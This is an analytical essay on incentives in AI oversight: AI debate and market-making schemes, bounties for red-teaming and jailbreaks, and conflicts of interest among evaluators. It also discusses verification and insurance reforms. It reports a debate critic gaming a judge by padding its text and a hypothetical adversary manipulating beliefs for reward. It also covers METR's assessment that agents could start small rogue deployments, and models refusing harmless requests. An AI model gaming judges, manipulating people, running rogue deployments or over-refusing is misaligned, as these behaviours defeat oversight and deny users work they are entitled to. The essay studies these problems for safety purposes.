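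The main theorem is that, under certain conditions, an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low average reward without using much more computing effort than the prover. The honest prover's argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority finding would stand even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed. A correct argument that depends on every step being exactly right may not be stable, and an honest prover with no stable alternative can lose.

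The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. In the corrected result, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful in practice only when each split produces a few parts.

### Does market making reward endless movement?

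Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a different arrangement, in which an AI system is rewarded for changing what someone believes. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, produces an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor updates its forecast, and the process repeats until the forecasts stop changing. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

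If the adversary collected its reward over the whole exchange, it could gain much more from a longer one. Suppose a person starts at 50%, updates correctly on every piece of evidence and ends up certain. If the evidence arrives all at once, the belief moves by 0.5. If each piece moves the belief up or down by 0.1, reaching certainty takes an average of 25 pieces and a total movement of 2.5. With steps of 0.01, it takes an average of 2,500 pieces and a total movement of 25. All the extra reward comes from moving the belief back and forth, because a belief that climbs steadily from 50% to certainty moves by 0.5 however many steps it takes.

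Hubinger recognises this danger. The proposal resembles an earlier idea by Katja Grace, who suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano rejected that idea because the liar would do best to split information into arbitrarily small pieces. Hubinger would make the adversary myopic, so that it maximises only its reward for the current step. Moving the belief by 0.5 now earns a myopic adversary more than moving it by 0.1, so it reveals everything that helps its case at once. The belief should also stop moving as the predictor improves, because arguments that the predictor has already anticipated no longer change its forecast.

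One commenter on the proposal doubted that training would reach that point. Suppose a person has to estimate the number of heads among a very large number of flipped coins but can inspect only one coin at a time. The person counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads, so each revealed coin moves the estimate by half a head. An adversary that reveals coins at random can earn a reward in every round, but it would earn nothing if the person gave the true total immediately.

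Hubinger replied that an adversary that chooses its arguments based on how the predictor will learn from them is not truly myopic. The commenter argued that ordinary training might produce such an adversary anyway. Hubinger proposed extra checks during training, including inspecting the model's internal workings, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether they would work.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and allows for agents without access to past information. This limit could make it harder for them to carry out a plan over several rounds, but it doesn't by itself make them indifferent to later rewards, which Hubinger needs them to be.

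The adversary could also benefit from ending the exchange early. Another commenter imagined a first argument that dramatically changes the person's mind and persuades them to read nothing further. The forecasts would then stop changing, and the process would treat the question as settled. Stable beliefs therefore don't prove that the person has heard the best arguments or that the answer is right.

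### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly not let the judge decide when to end the debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The judges could ask questions between rounds but couldn't add rounds.

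| Experiment | Judges | Length | Judges' pay or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, with a separate study of AI judges | Three rounds | Paid participants |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 507 people across five set-ups, and eight AI models | Three turns per debater | Participants from Prolific; no reward for the AI judges |
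| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Five pairings of an AI judge with stronger AI debaters | Two rounds of speeches | No training during the experiment |
| Kenton and colleagues | One weaker AI model | Two or three turns | No training or reward; only the debaters learned |

None of these experiments can show whether hourly pay makes judges prolong debates, but they suggest that a debate of fixed length can be useful, at least on the questions tested. Michael and colleagues had argued that debaters are less likely to lie when another round could always follow, and suggested this as one reason why earlier debates of one or two turns had failed to help judges. But in Rahman and colleagues' three-round debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with a single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* found a larger improvement, from 41.3%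 to 57.6%, among people judging claims about science and technology.

The results for AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* were less consistent. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been due to chance.

More discussion among judges after a debate did not reliably improve accuracy either. When people read a debate and then discussed it in groups, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. When the researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting initial beliefs and required a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Combining the human judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, produced their highest accuracy, 65.3%.

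In *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, an AI critic assessed another model's answer to a programming or logic problem before the judge ruled. This helped in three of the five critic-judge pairings, but removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, so paying for more rounds would have added little. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked much less itself after receiving a critique.

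Those debaters, however, had not trained against the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained theirs to win, a weaker judge became easier to exploit, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critic made up for the judge's weakness. Debate training also raised the solver's best accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution.

Their critic couldn't add turns, but it did gain from making them longer. In early runs without a word limit, its text grew substantially, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. In response, the researchers set limits of 50 to 150 words and added a penalty that grew with the excess.

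This penalty avoids the problem that worried the New York researchers, because a critic that expects to lose cannot end the debate sooner by arguing badly. It also restricts honest critics, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a longer explanation might sometimes have helped the judge. They have not yet found a rule that prevents padding without restricting honest critics.

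## Do red-team contractors gain from finding faults or from leaving them unfixed?

Most red-teamers earn money by finding faults and gain nothing if the developer leaves those faults unfixed. The exceptions are red-teamers who can report a fault later for a larger reward, and those who also sell protection against it. There are five common ways to pay red-teamers.

| Way of paying | What it rewards | What it does little to reward |
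|---|---|---|
| Bounty per accepted finding | Many findings, or severe ones if the fee rises with severity | Checking parts of a system that are probably sound |
| Prize pool | Finding more faults than rivals, or finding them sooner | Work after the contest closes |
| Day rate | More days of testing | Finishing early |
| Fixed engagement | A respectable list of findings by the deadline | Pursuing a difficult lead |
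| Retainer | Keeping the client | Findings that might end the relationship |

Testers on a day rate are paid per round, so they gain from delay if they can persuade the client that more remains to be tested. A fixed engagement removes that incentive but leaves the tester needing something to show. In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week of examining curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, reported a list of 22 issues in his weekly email of 12 June, one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

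A contractor hoping for repeat work will try to please the client. A client that wants its software hardened may like a long list of faults, while one about to launch a product may prefer a clean report. The temptation to deliver a clean report is stronger for evaluators who certify whole systems, while bug bounty hunters cannot sell one at all.

### What AI developers pay for

AI developers tend to separate ordinary security flaws from jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety measures. Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 cover its infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a separate, invitation-only programme that tested an unreleased system and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works consistently across many topics.

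OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak succeeded on all five questions in a biosafety challenge. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the private programme ongoing. OpenAI pays for partial successes only at its discretion, so these terms reward one complete jailbreak much more than many partial ones.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme that pays people to report other safety problems, such as an outsider hijacking a user's AI agent, which must work at least half the time to qualify. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems, and the finder's report must recommend steps to address them. The finder therefore has some reason to think about how to fix the problem.

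Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which people compete to make AI systems break their rules. Its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, offered $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sponsored it. About half the money, $86,000, was for the contestants with the most successful breaks. Another $45,000 was divided between periods of the contest and shared equally among the breaks in each period. For example, if contestants produced 3,000 breaks in the first two weeks, each break would earn $5 from that period's $15,000.

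Contestants could count only one break per forbidden behaviour on each model, so repeating a success earned nothing. Getting the same behaviour from another model did count, which rewarded breadth more than novelty. The contest also offered $10,000 to people who caught models refusing harmless requests, a fault developers can create by overcorrecting for other faults.

A break can be worth more to a contestant than the $5 it pays, because success in these contests can also lead to other work. The ten contestants with the most breaks were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Gray Swan also advertises the weekly challenges in its *Proving Ground* as a way to build a record that leads to well-paid security work.

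### Splitting and inflating findings

Someone who reports one flaw as three may hope to collect three bounties. Anthropic's rules allow one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that Google's reviewers also merge bugs they trace to the same problem. These rules make it less profitable to split a flaw into several reports, but they don't show how often people try it.

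There is better evidence that finders exaggerate severity. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. The curl team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below "high", the second most serious of its four levels. In a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg attributed the habit of labelling every report "critical" to hopes of a payout.

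Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so if finders nearly always err by overrating flaws, their financial incentive could explain it. But they may also overrate a flaw because they have just spent a week on it, or because they don't know how people use the software.

Money affects what people look for. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. Wang and colleagues found that people then reported more high-value bugs, as experienced hunters redirected their efforts and skilled newcomers joined. Exaggeration probably doesn't explain the increase, because Google's own engineers assessed each bug.

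### When AI made reports cheap

Bounty programs used to rely on the effort of writing a plausible report to discourage bad submissions. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, but having an engineer spend half an hour checking each one would cost $128,000 in total. Each finding cost about nine cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. Someone who could submit the findings without effort would recover the cost of the scan from $100 bounties if one in a thousand was accepted.

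The curl project offered bounties until the end of January 2026. Reports had more than doubled in 2025, and many were worthless AI-generated material, commonly called "slop". Some described crashes that never happened in functions that didn't exist. Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public, but none of this worked well enough. According to the policy announcing the end of the program, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

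The flow of reports had fallen substantially by 25 February, according to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026). However, curl had also switched to a different reporting system, which may have discouraged some people from reporting. In March it returned to HackerOne, its previous bounty platform, but still offered no money.

The reports came back anyway. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate but were now much better. Of these reports, 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 put the rate at about ten new reports a day.

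Ending the bounty reduced the number of reports only briefly, if at all. It may have improved their quality, but AI tools were improving over the same months, and curl's figures don't show how much each contributed.

Google's experience suggests that money attracts bad reports. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as saying that it was receiving more automated submissions and that the vast majority were not valid. Later that month, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called the AI-assisted reports curl receives "typically accurate and correct". Reporters to both had access to similar tools, but only Google was paying for reports. The comparison is rough because Google may call a report of a real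 bug invalid if the bug poses no security risk, while Stenberg would call that report accurate.

Some funders have started to emphasise repairs more. Google directed researchers to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund, paused new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80% of its payouts had been for discovering flaws and 20% for helping to fix them. Unlike a bounty for discovery, payment for repairs gives people a direct reason to get a fault fixed.

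### Proof moves the dispute to severity and duplicates

A bounty hunter is paid for demonstrating faults in a system, not merely for raising doubts about it. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of each security flaw, and Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as prioritising "concrete proof that a bug exists". This is an advantage over hourly pay, which lets a tester earn more by saying that something might still be wrong.

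But demonstrating a fault does not settle how much it matters. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), 41 were real problems, but the project accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. A bounty cannot explain the overclaiming, because there was none. The project had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level, so it might have accepted more as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

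Proofs that a fault exists have also become easier to produce. Stenberg says one that once took a reporter considerable work now takes "just a prompt or two". Many of these proofs show a fault that appears only under combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Requiring proof still excludes invented crashes, but it no longer ensures that the finder has spent much time on the problem.

The other common dispute is about who found a fault first. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, a 2022 paper, puts duplicates at 30–40% of bounty submissions. Since only the first report earns a reward, someone can spend weeks on a genuine fault and receive nothing.

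The company that pays usually decides these disputes. Anthropic determines at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and OpenAI's own teams assess submissions to its safety bounty. Rejecting or downgrading a finding saves the company money and makes its product look safer, so it has an interest in closing disputes early, but doing so can hurt its reputation among researchers. Bug hunters surveyed in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives* (2023) named communication problems, including disputes and unresponsive companies, as their biggest challenge, although their complaints don't show that the companies judged wrongly.

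Gray Swan's 2025 contest weakened the sponsors' financial interest in rejecting breaks. The prize money was fixed in advance, so rejecting a break saved them nothing. AI judges ruled first, and contestants could appeal to people at UK AISI, which was a sponsor but did not make the models. At a later contest, Gray Swan's own staff heard the appeals.

### Holding findings back

A finder can gain from leaving a fault unfixed if the reward for reporting it is likely to rise. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a reward that grows steadily over time, so the finder must weigh waiting for a higher reward against the risk that someone else reports the fault first.

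In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, for GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6. Someone who had found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in May could have doubled their reward by keeping quiet until then. If they had known the increase was coming, waiting would have been the better bet as long as the chance that a rival reported the jailbreak, or OpenAI fixed it, was less than 50%. In practice, they would have had to guess that the reward would rise. This example only illustrates the incentive and is not evidence that anyone waited.

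Contests held on fixed dates give people who find flaws a more predictable reason to delay reporting them. Google used to hold an annual contest called Pwnium for attacks on its Chrome software. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, announced that Google would accept such attacks all year instead, partly because anyone who found a prize-worthy set of flaws was "highly likely" to save it for the contest. This was the organiser's judgment, and the announcement gave no count of withheld flaws. The security company Trend Micro still ran a contest on fixed dates in 2026, with prizes for the first person to compromise each target, according to the Zero Day Initiative's rules.

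Bug hunters can also gain from incomplete repairs. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) lists, as one attraction of bounty programmes, the chance to be paid a second time for exploiting the same flaw after the company has patched it. A hunter who notices that a planned patch is inadequate could therefore gain by saying nothing until the company releases it.

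Competition limits this in an open bounty, but a contractor working alone faces less of it. A firm that finds ten faults and reports eight already has two to report in its next engagement. A client could guard against this by hiring a second team, or by planting known errors to see whether the contractor reports them. There seems to be no public evidence on whether AI red-team contractors hold findings back. Their contracts and working notes are rarely public, and a fault first reported in a second engagement may be one the contractor missed in the first.

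### Firms that sell both the test and the defence

A firm that sells protection can gain from a fault that stays unfixed, even if nobody pays it to find the fault. Once a developer repairs its model, customers have less need for a separate product that blocks attacks exploiting the fault. The firm also has a reason to emphasise faults that its product can guard against and to say less about those it can't.

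Several companies that run AI red-teaming contests also make defences. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, announced a red-teaming game with $100,000 in prizes in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Gray Swan told contestants in 2025 that it would not train its own defences on their attacks, and that the results would help AI developers secure their models. Sharing the results makes repairs more likely, but a contest in which many models fail still helps to advertise defences.

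There are good reasons for the same firm to look for faults and sell defences. People who study attacks are likely to build better defences, and a client that can reproduce a fault doesn't have to take the seller's word for it. It is unclear whether firms that sell defences report AI faults differently from firms that don't, because there appears to be no published comparison of the two on the same systems.

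AI developers can have a similar conflict when they test other people's software. Anthropic sells automated code review, so a long list of vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner could help advertise its models. The subject line of the email to curl mentioned 45 vulnerabilities, although 44 of them were rated low severity in the report. The curl team published the reports with its verdicts, so anyone can check how many it accepted. OpenAI's biology bounty requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes the same check much harder for outsiders.

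## Do evaluation vendors gain from open questions or from satisfied clients?

An evaluation vendor that depends on developers for money or access has a reason to keep those developers satisfied. A vendor that depends on donors who worry about AI, or that sells defences as some red-teaming firms do, has a reason to keep the risks looking serious, and some vendors have both reasons.

### How evaluators get their money

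METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, runs mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. Those companies do give it access to their models and "significant free tokens", meaning computing use they would normally charge for. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, notes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that refusing fees makes hiring harder, because METR competes for staff with the companies it assesses.

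Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly pursue their own aims, by contrast charges for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, on the grounds that evaluators in mature industries earn a fair fee. It refuses pay that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from those organisations outside the contract. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents, and it reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders.

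Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that also runs benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), takes both donations and contracts. Its *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, alongside work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its partners. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It also holds some semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio, so it gains slightly when the industry it measures does well. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, has a more direct conflict because it sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks.

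Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and wants to stop AI companies judging their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). His *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that aims to make outside auditing "effective and universal". AVERI accepts free computing credits from developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI* (2026). AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. The donors included two organisations with a stake in audits becoming common: Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up.

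The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it needs neither fees nor donations. Public money can bring a different conflict, as Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue about the United States. The official American evaluators all belong to the executive branch, which also buys AI and regulates the companies that make it. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers. The three want Congress to set up its own evaluator, because an executive agency would have little reason to look for a hidden bias in favour of the administration it serves.

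### Do vendors go easy on developers?

The best-documented case is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

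METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and the judgments METR made during it. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without public notice. Companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

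METR says the claims it dropped were neither solid enough to defend nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it stands by its conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for their approval. If METR's account is right, the softening affected details more than conclusions, but outsiders cannot check what it considered irrelevant. The right to leave quietly is a larger problem, because a fifth company could have dropped out after reading METR's private report about it, and readers would not know. METR does not say whether any company did.

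METR took no fee from any of the four companies, so a ban on fees would have changed nothing here. But METR does depend on the companies for access. A reader commenting on the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Avoiding comparisons may also have a legitimate purpose. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a report ranking companies puts pressure on the worst of them but makes all of them less willing to share private information. Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, and he says it would survive losing them. An assessor in that position can be blunt, but it may have less information. When AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety, gave Google a low security score because Google had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff said they found the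 site less credible.

A good test would give two teams the same access to the same model, but let the developer decide whether one team keeps its access in future while the law guarantees the other's. If the dependent team consistently published milder findings, that would be strong evidence of softening. An easier option would be for evaluators to deposit their private drafts with a regulator, which could later compare them with the published versions. Evaluators could also publish the number of companies that withdrew, although with so few developers the number alone might identify them.

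### Do vendors gain from alarm?

Apollo Research is the clearest example of a vendor with a commercial interest in continued concern about AI safety. When it announced its new structure, it predicted that AI safety would become a large market and said that it "actively" intended to "build out and shape this market". On 30 September 2026, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo sells monitoring products, so it could gain customers if senators and AI developers took that warning seriously.

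But the warning may be true, and people who study a danger closely are likely to be among the first to notice it. It was also awkward for a company that sells monitoring, because it implied that current detection tools are becoming less reliable. Apollo says it became a company because demand for its research and evaluations had outgrown what a non-profit could supply. None of this shows whether its new income has affected its warnings.

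METR's risk report also gave a reason for further assessment. It predicted that rogue deployments could become substantially harder to shut down within months, and METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. But the report said that agents could start only small rogue deployments, which an organisation trying to maximise alarm would be unlikely to report. The prediction could also prove wrong. If later assessments found no increase in the danger and METR reported this prominently, that would be evidence against the charge that it depends on alarm.

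One could score each vendor's past warnings against what happened, and compare vendors that sell safety products with those that don't. A vendor biased towards alarm should overestimate risks more often than it underestimates them. Scoring works better for frequent events, such as a model passing a dangerous-capability test within a year, than for catastrophes, which may never happen even if the warning was reasonable.

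Some people suspect that benchmark makers profit when old tests wear out. Epoch helped develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, it did further work for OpenAI on an audit of the benchmark's data and on a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a successor made up of unsolved problems.

Coefficient Giving has donated about $47.8 million to Epoch since June 2022. Gifts marked for benchmarks from all the donors Epoch lists total only $270,000, plus one from Schmidt Sciences with no stated amount. So most of Epoch's donor money does not depend on launching new tests. Any incentive to replace benchmarks is more likely to come from its contracts with developers, for which Epoch gives no amounts.

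### When is a new benchmark needed?

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models all score near the top. If two models score 97% and 98% on 300 questions, chance alone would often produce a gap that small, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points. If they score 40% and 55% on a harder test of the same length, the gap is nearly four times its standard error, so the harder test distinguishes them. A replacement is also justified if the questions have leaked into the models' training data, or if the old test no longer covers what people use the models for.

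The need for better evaluations is often real. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, argued that tests of dangerous capabilities were not on track to play the role people expected of them. It quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning that developers were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Applicants for such grants have a reason to describe existing tests as inadequate, but the models are in fact improving rapidly.

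A new benchmark adds little if it ranks models in the same order as an existing test on which models can still score higher, or if replacing a few faulty questions would have kept the old one useful. The maker can also influence how soon a benchmark wears out. One with a wide range of difficulty lasts longer, so a maker who is paid for each new benchmark has a reason to keep the range narrow. Researchers could check whether benchmarks from these makers wear out sooner than those from makers with general funding, after controlling for subject and year. Funders could also pay makers to keep old tests useful.

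### Changing who hires the evaluator

The main proposals for reform differ in who chooses the evaluator and what the evaluator must do to keep earning.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Where the money comes from | What protects the evaluator's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer's fees | Keeping both the client and the licence |
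| Mandatory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer's premiums | Helping the insurer predict and prevent losses |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Contributions from many developers | The fund's good opinion |
| Evaluator under Congress | Congress | Public money | Continued support from legislators |

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea of licensed verifiers to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets". Under her proposal, developers would have to pay for oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to safety standards. Dean Ball, another advocate, proposed a voluntary version. As *Liability for misuse of models* describes it, a developer that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than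 legislators do and can update their methods faster.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would normally choose and pay their own verifier, as borrowers do with credit-rating agencies. Verifiers would compete for clients, and an easy assessment might attract more of them than a rigorous one. If a certificate also brought legal protection, lenient verifiers would be even more attractive.

A verifier that needs a licence can lose all its clients if it writes soft reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of five developers, and that a harsh report has a 20% chance of driving the client away. A soft report then saves an expected $400,000 a year, but losing the licence would cost $10 million a year. The soft report is profitable only if it raises the chance of losing the licence by less than four percentage points. For a verifier with a single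 client, the threshold is 20 points. Licensing therefore does more to deter soft reports when a verifier has many clients, as long as the regulator is likely to notice such reports.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require this kind of verification for the largest developers. It covers two kinds of evaluator, and in both cases the developer hires the evaluator.

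A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the results. The rules don't address repeat business, so a developer could pay the full fee for a critical audit and hire a different auditor the following year.

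A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the safety framework was good enough and whether the company managed its risks adequately in practice. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Commerce Department. Probably few developers are this large, so a verifier might have only one or two clients, which would weaken the threat of losing its licence.

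The verifier would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If its contract paid per report, it could earn more by reporting more often, while a flat annual fee would reward it for doing the minimum. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not demand changes to a finished report before officials saw it, though it could still pressure the verifier during the writing.

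The government would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule discourages lenient reports, but it also rewards a verifier for listing every conceivable weakness in case one later matters. The bill would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also reduces what a verifier could lose by approving a model carelessly.

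Fathom supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers without writing one testing method into law. King also praises this flexibility in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks "truly independent verification". The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this concern, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

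Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee in early September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for the committee to consider it that month. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

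Some states have acted separately. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, failed this session. Virginia has ordered a study of the verifier model.

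### Insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepted a developer's reassurances too easily would have to pay for the resulting harm, which would give it a reason to hire demanding evaluators. If it exaggerated the risk, the developer could buy cheaper cover elsewhere. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) adds that an insurer may invest in safety that no single client would pay for. For example, a company that insures a whole neighbourhood against fire gains when one house becomes safer, because the neighbouring houses become safer too.

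This works less well for rare disasters that cost more than the insurer owns. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its insurer has $10 billion. Inspections that halved the risk would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $50 million. An insurer that did no inspections would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time it could undercut more careful rivals.

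Insurers may also lack the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. That argument is mainly about businesses that use AI, though, and a law requiring developers to buy insurance could also require them to give insurers access.

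Trout (2024) proposed a public alternative in which developers above a computing threshold would pay a mandatory fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, which Trout suggested measuring by computing power. If the fee depended on computing power alone, a favourable report from an evaluator would not lower a developer's bill, but neither would making the same model safer.

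### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It cites the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned consulting fees from Enron while checking its accounts. A trial in Gujarat, India, tested pooled pay for environmental auditors. The paper suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimates that a top company's contribution would be $10–50 million. At AVERI's budget of about $464,000 per employee a year, one such contribution could support about 22 to 108 people.

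If developers paid into a shared fund for assessors, an assessor would no longer lose income by upsetting one developer. Assessors as a group would also gain little from raising alarm, because the fund would grow with the industry's spending rather than with how dangerous the industry seemed. They might still compete for a larger share by presenting their own specialty as the most urgent. If contributions were voluntary, developers could also threaten to stop paying after several critical reports.

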